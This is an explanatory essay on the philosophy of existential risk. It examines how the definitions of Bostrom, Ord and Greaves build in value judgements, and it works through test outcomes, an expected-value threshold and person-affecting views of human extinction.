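# Whose values decide what counts as an existential catastrophe

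## What an existential catastrophe is, and where values enter the definition

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had, and an existential risk is a risk of such an event. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and a research field has since grown around it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes the field as on the rise, featured in a report by the UN Secretary-General and backed by hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropic funding. The dangers it studies include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence, any of which might conceivably kill everyone. The definition also covers futures in which people survive but most of the potential value is permanently lost, and identifying such a future requires some view of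 what makes a future valuable.

Informed people disagree, for instance, about whether the following would be an existential catastrophe. Humanity lives in peace, shares what it has fairly and keeps within the planet's means for a billion years, roughly until the brightening sun makes Earth uninhabitable. It never leaves Earth or makes major technological progress. To many people this will sound like a success. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in *Global Policy* in 2013, Bostrom (2012) calls it "plateauing" and counts it as an existential catastrophe because such a civilisation never reaches technological maturity. He defines that as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest attainable.

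The argument for this is mostly arithmetic. Bostrom assumes that Earth could sustain at least a billion people at a time. Over a billion years, that gives about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, or 10¹⁸ years of life. His lower bound for the biological human life that the reachable universe could support is 10³⁴ years, about 10¹⁶ times as much. Including minds that run on computers raises the bound to 10⁵⁴ years of experience. If value grows in proportion to the amount of good life, a civilisation that stays on Earth loses nearly all the value it could have had, however pleasant it is. Without that assumption, the figures prove very little.

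Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's scheme treats this future and near-term extinction in a nuclear war as morally equivalent, which many people would probably find unintuitive. This slightly overstates Bostrom's view, since two outcomes can belong to one category without being equally bad. But the objection has some basis, because he does say that the other kinds of existential catastrophe are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction.

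The philosopher Toby Ord conditionally agrees with Bostrom here. In a passage of *The Precipice* (2020) reproduced by the research group Convergence Analysis, he wrote that *if* humanity's potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, then merely locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. His example was irrevocably giving up further technological progress. He compared this to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at the time, but the child may have lost most of what its life could have been. The comparison will persuade people who already think of humanity as a child, but not those who think it has already grown up and is content as it is.

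People who know the literature still disagree about this. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, a contributor who signs as H.F. asked why humanity could not simply accept a long future without advanced AI, life extension or any other alteration of the human condition. Most of the effective altruists H.F. had talked to called such a future suboptimal, undesirable or best avoided. H.F. was reporting conversations, not survey results, but these people had thought about the question.

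### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called a risk existential if its bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 paper specified that the extinction must be premature and replaced the curtailment of potential with "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Convergence Analysis presents both definitions alongside Ord's shorter one, which defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

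"Desirable" is the plainest value word of the three. Any surviving civilisation will develop in some way, but the 2013 definition covers only the loss of potential for development worth wanting. Bostrom had already raised this difficulty in 2002, when one of his categories, "shrieks", covered futures in which people pass beyond present human limits but realise only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. He admitted that nobody can tell which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. He gave the example of people now alive, many of whom would very much like to reach a posthuman world themselves. If "desirable" is defined to give special weight to them, even a smooth arrival eighty years from now would be an existential catastrophe, because nearly all of them would have died first. Bostrom declined to settle whether to define the word that way.

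"Potential" looks more neutral. It is not. Among the things humanity could become is a civilisation of torturers, and extinction would remove that possibility along with all the others, yet nobody would list it as part of the potential lost. When Ord described humanity's potential in a 2019 talk on his book, he spoke of flourishing, beauty, just societies and profound discoveries. In the book he chose not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines our potential. This keeps his definition open to people of many moral outlooks, at a price: two readers can accept it word for word and then sort the same futures differently. Cremer and Kemp press the point. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality, they argue, may see nothing abhorrent in a long future without industry. (They also charge that the definitions express the values of a small minority.)

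The qualifiers in these definitions also need defining. Bostrom defines "premature" as "before reaching technological maturity", so a civilisation that fulfils a good part of its potential and then dies out as the universe cools counts as an "existential success". "Drastic" remains loosely defined. Ord deliberately leaves his threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of our potential be gone and very little remain. An earlier definition, which he and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed in 2015, is based on losing a large fraction of the future's expected value, which is the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

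Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life of any species, because he sees no reason to think that the biological boundary of *Homo sapiens* matches what we have reason to value. Ord also uses the word broadly. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage from his book in which he makes clear that he does not mean to leave out the environment, other animals or our successors.

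### Bostrom's four classes

The 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. Human extinction is the end of humanity before it reaches technological maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches that maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, collapses again each time it recovers, or levels off. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a way that allows only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and then permanently loses them.

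Bostrom observes that we can identify extinction and stagnation using purely descriptive criteria, but need a value judgement to identify flawed realisation and later ruin. He compares the concept of existential risk to the concept of democracy. Anyone can see that a black hole is not a democracy, but classifying some other cases requires taking a stand on a question of value.

This is correct but incomplete. The peaceful billion years count as stagnation, one of the descriptive classes. Applying that label requires checking only whether the civilisation ever became technologically mature, not whether its people were happy. The value judgement lies in the earlier decision to draw the line at technological maturity. Bostrom defends that decision by arguing that mature technology could produce outcomes of great value, such as astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. A person who puts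 little weight on such numbers can accept every fact in the case and still question why the line is drawn there.

Bostrom did not always treat extinction as a descriptive matter. In 2002 he wrote that if not existing really were better, humanity's voluntary end should not count as an existential disaster, and that his definition implicitly assumed being alive is not worse. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that some theories of value would find relatively benign. He added that an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, since it might, for example, prevent a worse one. The later definition therefore provides a clear test for extinction but no longer guarantees that whatever meets the test is bad.

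### The Good, and who judges it

A risk, as Bostrom notes, is a prospect that someone evaluates negatively. How serious a risk is, and whether it is a risk at all, therefore depends on the standard of evaluation. That standard could be one agent's preferences, which would suit an adviser working for that agent. Bostrom wanted an ethical standard. For simplicity, he assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person already exists. He said he was not trying to settle the ethical disputes behind these assumptions.

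The Good is what makes an outcome better or worse overall. Which actions are right is a separate matter, since a person can agree that an outcome would be best and still refuse to lie or kill to bring it about. An axiology is a theory of the Good, and it ranks outcomes from better to worse. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it, and some axiologies rank outcomes by welfare alone. One of these is the total view, which Greaves (2023) calls totalism in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. It holds that an outcome is better when the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives adds up to a larger sum. Other axiologies include other things besides welfare. Robert Adams, a philosopher whom Bostrom quotes at length, thought that the shape of human history and its continuity with the past are of interest in their own right, beyond the quality of life of the population at any given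 time.

The evaluator is the person or group whose values and evidence produce the verdict. The definition must include evidence because two people with exactly the same axiology may still disagree about whether a new world dictatorship is an existential catastrophe. One may expect it to fall within a century, while the other expects it to last forever.

### Whether it can last and whether it is worth having

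Arguments about the peaceful billion years often conflate whether such a civilisation could last with whether it would be worth having. Bostrom doubts that it could last. He argues that the longer the period, the more likely it is to end, either in progress towards technological maturity or in collapse and perhaps extinction. H.F. later came to a similar doubt, adding a note in January 2024 that permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed a realistic option. Someone could share these doubts and still think that a plateau would be a good way for humanity to spend its time.

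A civilisation can also last a long time and be worth little. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. On the launch pad, a rocket is in a fairly sustainable state and could stand for a long time before wind and weather destroyed it. In space, it could travel for a very long time. In mid-air, it is burning fuel that will soon run out, and the worst thing the crew could do is slow it to a hover, which would make the fuel last longer but end in a crash. Bostrom concludes that humanity should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than a sustainable state. The comparison depends on the premise that rockets are for going to space, so someone who thinks the launch pad is a good place to be will draw a different lesson from it.

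A viable civilisation can last and can support what an evaluator thinks a civilisation is for. Even judging whether it can last involves some values, because someone has to decide how long is long enough. H.F. had in mind something over 10,000 years, compared with the billion years in the opening case.

### Six test outcomes

The descriptions of the six futures below specify the facts, including how long things last, so any remaining disagreement is about values. The sixth comes from *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article published by the research organisation Forethought.

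- (A) Early painless extinction: some decades from now every human being dies at the same moment, without warning and without pain. No other intelligent life ever takes humanity's place.
- (B) A lasting Earth-bound civilisation: people live on Earth in peace and fairness for a billion years, with technology much as it is today. No regime holds progress back by force; it just stops.
- (C) A permanent world dictatorship with comfortable subjects: a single regime rules everyone, nobody can ever remove it, and it keeps people healthy, well fed and entertained. They have no say in how they live, and most of them do not miss it.
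- (D) Replacement by sentient machines: machines that humans built take over the world, the last humans die out, and a machine civilisation spreads and endures. The machines are at least as intelligent as people were, and they have experiences of their own, most of them good.
- (E) A vast happy civilisation in which a minority suffers extremely: trillions of people on many planets lead very happy lives. About one in a thousand spends a whole life in agony, and this never changes.
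- (F) Common-sense utopia: a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or away from it, free to do almost anything that harms nobody and to choose among many cultures. Science advances safely, bargaining has taken the place of war, nature has recovered, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

Several of these are deliberately milder than the versions in the literature. Greaves takes the value of humanity's future to be whatever immediate, painless extinction would destroy. A is also free of fear and pain, so the only losses are the lives cut short and the lives that never begin. In Bostrom's version of a plateau, a stable global regime blocks technological change, but B has no such regime. Ord describes a "world in chains" under an oppressive totalitarian government. C is closer to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which Bostrom cited in 2002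 as a well-known example of a static order that limits progress. In Bostrom's example of machines replacing people, the machines aren't conscious, so arguably nobody enjoys the wealth, whereas the machines in D do enjoy it. E isolates the question of how to weigh suffering against happiness. F meets nearly all of ordinary morality's requirements for a society, though its population is tiny compared with the numbers in Bostrom's estimates.

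## How a definition turns values into a verdict

The facts of the six test outcomes are fixed, but a real event, such as a coup or a new weapon, leaves many futures possible, some more likely than others. To decide whether such an event is an existential catastrophe, an evaluator needs a rule that turns values and probabilities into a yes or a no. Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, compares the candidate rules.

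She uses early extinction as her benchmark. For simplicity, she assumes it would be enormously bad, and she counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad or worse. She measures the value of humanity's future by what immediate, painless extinction would destroy, so nobody has to decide which outcomes are worth exactly zero. The measure also leaves out anything good that would happen with or without us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet.

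### From actual value to expected value

The simplest rule defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This judges an event by its actual consequences, so nobody living through it can apply the rule with certainty. If a world dictatorship looks permanent but falls after thirty years, it was never an existential catastrophe, and the people who called it one were wrong, although they had good reason to think so. They could still have sensibly called the takeover an existential *risk*, because they could have assigned a high probability to its causing such a loss.

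The rule also has odd results for trivial acts. Helping someone across the road slightly changes the timing of their day, which can eventually change which people are born. If one of those people founds a permanent tyranny a century from now, then under the rule the help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this is strange but perhaps harmless. Refusing to help was just as likely to lead to a tyranny, so the rule gives nobody a reason to refuse.

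Requiring the harm to lie within the event itself, as the deaths in a tsunami do, would exclude the cases the concept exists for, such as extinction and permanent tyranny, because nearly all of the loss in those cases comes in the ages afterward. It would be better to require that the loss be reasonably predictable. But that rule already relies on probabilities, so it is simpler to include them explicitly in the definition.

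Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They were responding to a problem with Bostrom's definition, which requires the permanent destruction of potential. In their example, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. If we deny that this is an existential catastrophe, we exclude the kind of event we most want to avoid, but if we call it one and humanity later escapes, we were wrong to call the loss permanent. Using expected value solves the problem because the takeover greatly reduces expected value without eliminating it, so it counts as a catastrophe when it happens, even if humanity later escapes.

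If humanity does escape, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", meaning an event after which the future has much more expected value than before. They borrow "eucatastrophe" from Tolkien, who used it for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

### Why the best remaining future is a poor measure of potential

Most writers on existential risk still speak of lost potential. In a note to his book, Ord suggested a simple reading, in which our potential is worth as much as the best future still open to us. On this reading, an existential catastrophe is an event that leaves the best remaining future worth only a small fraction of the best we could have reached before.

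One of Greaves's two objections is that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. If you skip a party, you may miss the person you would have spent your life with, but you could still meet them some other way. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back in place. So the best possible future might be as good after a disaster as before it. Counting only realistic possibilities would bring probabilities back in, because "realistic" here just means "not too improbable".

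Her other objection is a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, with about a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 1,000 and a lasting dictatorship 1, and that a free future was certain before the takeover. Afterwards the best remaining future is still worth 1,000, so on the simple reading humanity has lost no potential, but expected value has dropped from 1,000 to about 11. Almost anyone who thinks the dictatorship dreadful will want the concept to cover this takeover, and only the expected-value measure does.

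If the hatch later closes in the same example, expected value falls from about 11 to 1, a loss of more than 90% of what was left. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that, under the expected-value definition, humanity has then had two existential catastrophes. The second destroyed only about 1% of what humanity had before the takeover. The label therefore depends on the size of a loss relative to what remained at the time, not on its absolute size.

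*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022) notes that an excellent future is "open" to a totalitarian regime in the sense that the regime could choose it if it wanted to. In the same sense, Carlsmith could jump out of a window, although he won't.

Ord also mentions a reading on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy. Greaves rejects it because many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes because humanity will not follow anything like the best policy. Her objection seems right, but in the case of a dictatorship it assumes that the dictators count as part of humanity. The best policy would then have them resign, so their takeover would not count as a loss of potential. If nobody could end the dictatorship, even the best policy would leave its subjects stuck, and the takeover would still count as a loss.

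Greaves concludes that a sensible reading of "potential" amounts to expected value, and that it is less confusing to say "expected value". A drawback is that the evaluator then has to say how good the future was likely to be before the event, a question people could avoid when they spoke of potential.

### The test in symbols

Let V be the value of how things turn out, and E[V] its expected value as matters stand. C is the event under examination, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. C is an existential catastrophe if

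E[V] − E[V given C] > α(E[V] − E[V given X])

The left side is the expected value that C would destroy. The bracket on the right is the whole expected value of humanity's future, which immediate extinction would destroy. The catastrophe threshold α is a fraction below 1. If α is 90%, an event counts as an existential catastrophe when it would destroy more than 90% as much expected value as extinction would.

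The word "given" should refer to what C would cause, not to what C would be evidence for. Greaves shows the difference with a case called "Secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship rules the world. Most people live grimly but hope to overthrow it within their lifetimes. One day they learn that its technology had already made it impossible to remove.

Suppose that before the discovery, people thought the regime had a 10% chance of being permanent. The usual way to compute a probability given some event, called conditioning, is to discard every possibility in which the event does not happen and scale up the probabilities of the rest. The regime is permanent in nearly all the possibilities where people find solid proof that it is, so conditioning on the discovery raises the 10% to almost 100%. Expected value then collapses, and the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe, even though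 the takeover did the damage.

Greaves prefers an operation called counterfactual imaging. It takes each possibility in which C does not happen and moves its probability to what would have followed if C had happened, without changing earlier history. If the regime is fragile, any proof of its permanence that people found would have been misleading, and the regime would be as fragile as before. The probability of permanence therefore stays at 10%, and the discovery counts as terrible news about a catastrophe that had already taken place.

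Carlsmith raises the same difficulty with a different example. Under a definition based on someone's expectations, learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought could be an existential catastrophe, because so much expected value would vanish. On the causal reading it isn't one, since learning the size of the universe does not shrink it. (The news might make people give up on the future, and the test would rightly count any damage that followed from that.)

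Extinction would not count as an existential catastrophe if the test were a sudden drop in the evaluator's expectations over time, though such a test may seem easier. Extinction kills the evaluator, so nobody is left whose expectations could drop.

A definition also has to specify which probabilities to use. Greaves uses the ones that the evaluator's evidence supports, regardless of how the evaluator feels. Otherwise, a bad day or a tingle in the little finger could count as an existential catastrophe if it made someone more pessimistic about humanity, which would be absurd. Carlsmith wants a similar standard, closer to what he would believe after six months of thought than to what he believes now.

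Evidence-based probabilities make it awkward to classify past events as catastrophes. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known it ever since, an evaluator in 2023 already takes it into account, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the probabilities. Greaves proposes asking whether it *was* a catastrophe relative to the evidence people had before it occurred. Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem by using objective probabilities, which President Kennedy presumably had in mind when he put the chance of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves takes this option seriously, but it requires choosing a level of description, since the chance of a war may look different to a physicist and a political scientist, and she finds that complication unhelpful.

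Her preferred definition adds that the loss must be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, and then dies, after which life goes back to normal. With enough victims, the loss could equal that of extinction. She would not count this as an existential catastrophe because the catastrophes that people really fear lower the value of the whole future, and the sadist's does not. "Permanent" has to describe the *expected* loss. Otherwise, an unlikely escape from the takeover would mean that it had never been a catastrophe, and the earlier puzzle would return.

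### How large a loss

Greaves says that α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is equally vague. Others lean towards the higher threshold. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* proposes a loss of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. It classes smaller lasting losses separately as "non-existential trajectory changes", which it says may still be important. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving futures in which humanity survives, uses "existential catastrophe" to mean a near-total loss of value.

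The choice of threshold would hardly matter if every likely future were either very good or nearly worthless, because few events would then destroy between 50% and 90% of the future's value. Bostrom wrote that the concept is most useful to the extent that futures divide in this way. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that they probably do not, partly because groups with different values may share the resources of space, so the total value could fall anywhere in between.

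The article's example of a strong world government shows how a threshold can mislead. In the example, advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future permanently 5% less valuable. On any of the thresholds above, extinction counts as an existential catastrophe but the 5% loss does not, so someone who only wanted to avoid existential catastrophes would choose the government. Yet if a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

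Objections of this kind led Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, to argue against the category. Arepo complains that if it includes long but poor futures, it is unclear how much welfare must be missing for a future to count. Arepo would keep sharp categories for differences in kind and estimate the size of differences in degree. This is a fair complaint about using the label to set priorities. It is less damaging if the label only picks out events that deserve attention, and people then estimate how much would be lost in each.

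The fraction α applies to the expected value of the future, which may be much lower than the value of the best future we could have. MacAskill gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, gets a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. He says that his own views are close to this. The expected value is then 8% of the best. Suppose some event fixed the future permanently at 5% of the best. It would destroy three-eighths of the expected value, too little to count as an existential catastrophe even with α at 50%, although 95% of what humanity could have achieved would be out of reach. Bostrom's definition instead compares us with the most optimistic future we could reach, so, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out, it counts a mere failure to achieve something wonderful as a catastrophe.

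### Two evaluators and one event

The figures in the following example are invented. Two evaluators agree on all the facts, including the probability of each of three possible futures: humanity expands into space, settles into a stable civilisation on Earth, or falls under a permanent dictatorship. Evaluator 1 thinks that value grows with the amount of good life, so a civilisation spread over many worlds is worth far more than one on a single planet. Evaluator 2 thinks that a good society on Earth already has most of what is worth having.

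| Future | Probability | Value to Evaluator 1 | Value to Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion into space | 0.3 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Stable Earth | 0.5 | 10 | 90 |
| Dictatorship | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| Immediate extinction (benchmark) | – | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | – | 305.2 | 76 |

Suppose something permanently confines humanity to a stable Earth. For Evaluator 1, expected value falls from 305.2 to 10, a loss of about 97%, which is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. For Evaluator 2, it rises from 76 to 90. Evaluator 1 should therefore accept almost any sacrifice to prevent the event, while Evaluator 2 should welcome it.

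Evaluator 2 gains 14 points because removing the possibility of dictatorship adds 17 and losing the chance of expansion subtracts 3. The loss is small because expansion had a probability of 0.3 and was only slightly better than a stable Earth. The verdict therefore depends on how the event is described as well as on the evaluator's values. If humanity lost only the ability to leave Earth, and the odds of dictatorship relative to stability stayed the same, Evaluator 2 would lose about 14% of expected value, which is well short of a catastrophe, while Evaluator 1 would lose about 98%.

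The two evaluators agree about the dictatorship, which would remove more than 99% of expected value for Evaluator 1 and about 93% for Evaluator 2. They disagree again about whether certain expansion into space would be a eucatastrophe, which by Greaves's measure requires a gain comparable to the whole existing expected value. For Evaluator 1, it would qualify because it would add 695 points, more than twice what extinction would take away. For Evaluator 2, it would add 24 points to the existing 76, which is too small a gain to qualify.

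Changing the probabilities can reverse a verdict even if the values stay the same. Suppose Evaluator 1 values space settlement as much as before but now thinks that expansion has only a 1% chance and a stable Earth a 79% chance. Expected value is then 18.1, and confinement would remove about 45% of it. That is less than an α of 50%, so confinement no longer counts as an existential catastrophe.

Arepo also points out that if a happy Earth-bound civilisation counts as an existential catastrophe, then everybody rejecting the total view would itself be an existential catastrophe if it led them to stay on Earth. Arepo strongly favours total views but still thinks the terminology should not settle the matter. In the example, Evaluator 1 would have to regard it as a disaster if everyone were persuaded to think like Evaluator 2, while Evaluator 2, using the same formula, would think people had corrected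 a mistake.

The test compares each evaluator's losses only with that evaluator's own benchmark. If we multiplied all of Evaluator 2's values by a thousand, or added fifty to each, every verdict would stay the same. The two columns use different units, and the test doesn't convert between them, so a loss of 304 points for Evaluator 1 and 71 for Evaluator 2 doesn't show that the dictatorship matters more to Evaluator 1.

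### When the future is worth less than nothing

The formula assumes that extinction would be a loss. Some people doubt this, for example because they give great weight to suffering or to the harm that humans do to animals. For them, the expected value of the future is lower than that of extinction, and the bracketed term on the right of the formula is negative.

A third evaluator assigns the future an expected value of −100 and extinction a value of 0. With α at 90%, the right-hand side is −90, so any event that "destroys" more than −90 points is an existential catastrophe. An event that changes nothing "destroys" 0 points, which is more than −90, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. So does an event that makes the future half as bad, because it raises expected value from −100 to −50 and thus "destroys" −50 points. Extinction "destroys" −100 points, which is less than −90, so it does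 not count.

This evaluator would want extinction not to count. The other verdicts are nonsense, and they follow from the choice of benchmark. Greaves grants that her definitions pick out very bad events only if early extinction is enormously bad, and that people who think otherwise need a different benchmark. She expects them to still want a concept of this kind, since most of them would regard a totalitarian takeover enabled by technology as a catastrophe.

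An obvious repair is to ignore the minus sign on the right and require that C make things worse by at least a fraction α of the distance between the expected future and extinction. Events that change nothing then no longer count as catastrophes. But the benchmark is still not useful to people who think the future's good and bad prospects nearly cancel out, leaving an expected value close to zero. Someone might give equal chances to a future worth 1,000 and one worth −998. The expected value is 1, so extinction would lower it by one point. An event that shifted a tenth of a percentage point of probability from the good future to the bad one would lower it by about two points. That event would count as an existential catastrophe, and as a worse one than extinction.

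Greaves leaves open what should replace it, because that depends on why the evaluator thinks extinction is not so bad. In her example, the reason is the harm that humans do to animals. The evaluator could then base the benchmark on the value of the human lives alone that extinction would prevent, while still counting animals when judging how bad an event would be. Someone who objects to suffering as such would need a different benchmark, and might start from the totalitarian takeover that Greaves expects them to condemn.

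### Two ways to disagree

Greaves notes that people with different values can disagree about existential catastrophes in two ways, depending on how the term is defined. They may agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad those events are, or whether they are bad at all. Or they may agree that any existential catastrophe is terrible but disagree about which events count as one.

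A descriptive definition, which uses no value words, leads to the first kind. If "existential catastrophe" simply meant early extinction, the evaluator who expects a future worth −100 would agree that extinction is an existential catastrophe but consider it an improvement. The expected-value test leads to the second kind. Evaluators 1 and 2 both regard an existential catastrophe as nearly as bad as extinction, but they disagree about whether confinement to Earth is one.

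Greaves does not think that either arrangement is clearly better for useful discussion. If people agree on which events count as existential catastrophes but not on how bad those events are, some of them may reject the goal of "reducing existential risk". If they agree on how bad an existential catastrophe is but not on which events count as one, they are estimating the probabilities of different events. With the probabilities in the table, Evaluator 1 would say that humanity has a 70% chance of ending in an existential catastrophe, counting both the stable Earth and the dictatorship. Evaluator 2 would count only the dictatorship and say 20%. A survey that recorded the two numbers would make the evaluators appear to disagree about what is going to happen, even though they assign the same probability to each outcome.

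## Whether early human extinction is a catastrophe

Evaluators 1 and 2 both gave extinction a value of zero and every surviving future a higher value, so they necessarily counted extinction as a loss. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be a catastrophe, though writers on existential risk often treat it as the one undisputed case. Greaves calls it controversial whether premature extinction would be enormously bad, "or even whether it would be bad at all". The claim that extinction would be bad is much easier to defend than the claim that it would be bad on the scale her benchmark requires.

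The dispute is about timing. As IAI's *Is extinction bad?* notes, every species dies out eventually, but when it does so is not fixed.

### Parfit's comparison and the total view

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which gap is larger. Parfit thought the gap between the two wars was much larger than the gap between peace and the first war. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, a write-up of a podcast interview, notes that the comparison assumes the surviving 1% could eventually rebuild civilisation. Psychologists have since put versions of Parfit's question to the public.

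With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. If only deaths counted, the first gap would be 99 times as large as the second. The total view also counts everyone who would have lived later. On Bostrom's figure for a billion years on Earth, that is about 10¹⁶ people, which makes the second gap more than a million times as large as the first. Even if the survivors' descendants had only one chance in a thousand of lasting that long, the second gap would be over a thousand times as large. Hear This Idea reports an estimate by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who gave humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting another billion years and, if it did, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion years. On those odds, the expected length of humanity's future is at least 10 billion years.

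The argument works only if those later lives are good on balance. Hear This Idea points to rising life satisfaction, falling child mortality and the spread of democracy over the past century. These trends are decent evidence about the next century but little evidence about the next billion years.

The best-known objection to the total view is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The argument starts with a population of very happy people. Adding as many people again, only slightly less happy, seems to make things better, since nobody is worse off and the newcomers have good lives. Leveling the two groups at a point a little above their average seems better still, and it leaves twice as many people, each slightly less happy than the people at the start. Enough repetitions lead to a huge population whose lives are barely worth living, and the total view ranks it above the original one.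 To avoid this, we have to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" carries over from each step to the next. Switching to average welfare doesn't help, because it implies that if the only person alive were in agony, adding a billion people in slightly milder agony would be an improvement.

This objection matters less for extinction than it first seems. Someone can deny that many barely tolerable lives add up to great value and still think 10¹⁶ good lives are worth far more than 7.92 billion.

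On the total view, outcome A, the early painless extinction, is a catastrophe on the largest scale. Outcome E, the vast happy civilisation with a suffering minority, is probably a great success. It has 999 very happy people for each person in agony, so it is better than extinction unless a life of agony is more than 999 times as bad as a very happy life is good. The total view doesn't specify that ratio. If it were ten to one, the agony would make the civilisation about 1.1% less valuable than if everyone were very happy. No threshold in the literature would make a loss of that size an existential catastrophe.

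### When nobody misses the future

On a strict person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who never exist can't be worse off, so the 10¹⁶ possible future lives don't count. Parfit's first gap, between peace and a war that kills 99% of people, is then larger than his second, between that war and one that kills everyone.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a related result in 2017 using contractualism, a theory of right action on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considered four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people who exist, and cause them psychological trauma. Under contractualism, the only complaints that count are those that particular people could make on their own behalf, and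 she concluded that only the last two reasons qualify.

Outcome A involves no pain or dread, so the remaining harm is the deaths themselves. If eight billion people have forty years left on average, they would lose 320 billion years of life, which would be by far the worst thing that has ever happened. On the total view, the loss also includes the 10¹⁸ years of life that Bostrom's Earth-bound future would contain, about three million times as many.

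We can't use Greaves's test to decide which of these losses is large enough. If we put extinction in place of the event C, the same quantity appears on both sides, multiplied on the right by α, which is less than 1. Extinction therefore passes whenever it is bad at all. The views give different results when we test other events. For a strict person-affecting evaluator, Parfit's 99% war destroys about 99% of what extinction would destroy, which exceeds an α of 90% even if civilisation fully recovers. On the total view, the war destroys less than a millionth of what extinction would. Greaves also requires the loss to be permanent. That might exclude the war, but only because of the good centuries after the recovery, and those centuries add nothing on the strict person-affecting view.

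So someone with a person-affecting view can call A an existential catastrophe and still see little reason to work harder to prevent it than to prevent a war that leaves 80 million survivors. Much of the case for giving existential risks special priority depends on rejecting that conclusion.

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, discusses whether extinction would be bad if a machine with values at odds with ours caused it. Torres's earlier work distinguishes going extinct, a process that people live through, from being extinct, the state afterwards. People who find nothing bad in the state can still condemn nearly every realistic way of reaching it, since those ways involve mass violence, disease or hunger. A is unusual because the process could account for so little of its badness.

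Finneron-Burns and the philosopher Johann Frick both rely on the assumption that merely possible people have no claim on us. In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue that neither theory requires this assumption. They draw on Parfit's late suggestion that coming into existence can be good *for* a person without being better for them than never existing. If that is right, possible people could have some claim to exist, though perhaps a weaker one than existing people have to our help. A defender of the person-affecting view can reply that ignoring such a claim wrongs nobody who ever exists. The disagreement seems to be about whether there can be a complaint when nobody exists to make it.

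### Whether misery counts for more than happiness

Outcome E is a problem for person-affecting views. If the welfare of new people never counts, the billions who will live in agony are no reason against bringing E about, which hardly anyone believes. Many defenders therefore accept the procreation asymmetry, which holds that the misery a life would contain counts against creating it, but the happiness it would contain does not count in favour. Applied simply, this makes E dreadful, because billions of wretched lives count against it and nothing counts in its favour. Over enough generations, those lives outweigh even the deaths in A. The same reasoning counts against every realistic future, since all of them contain some miserable people, so the view appears to recommend extinction rather than just lower its stakes.

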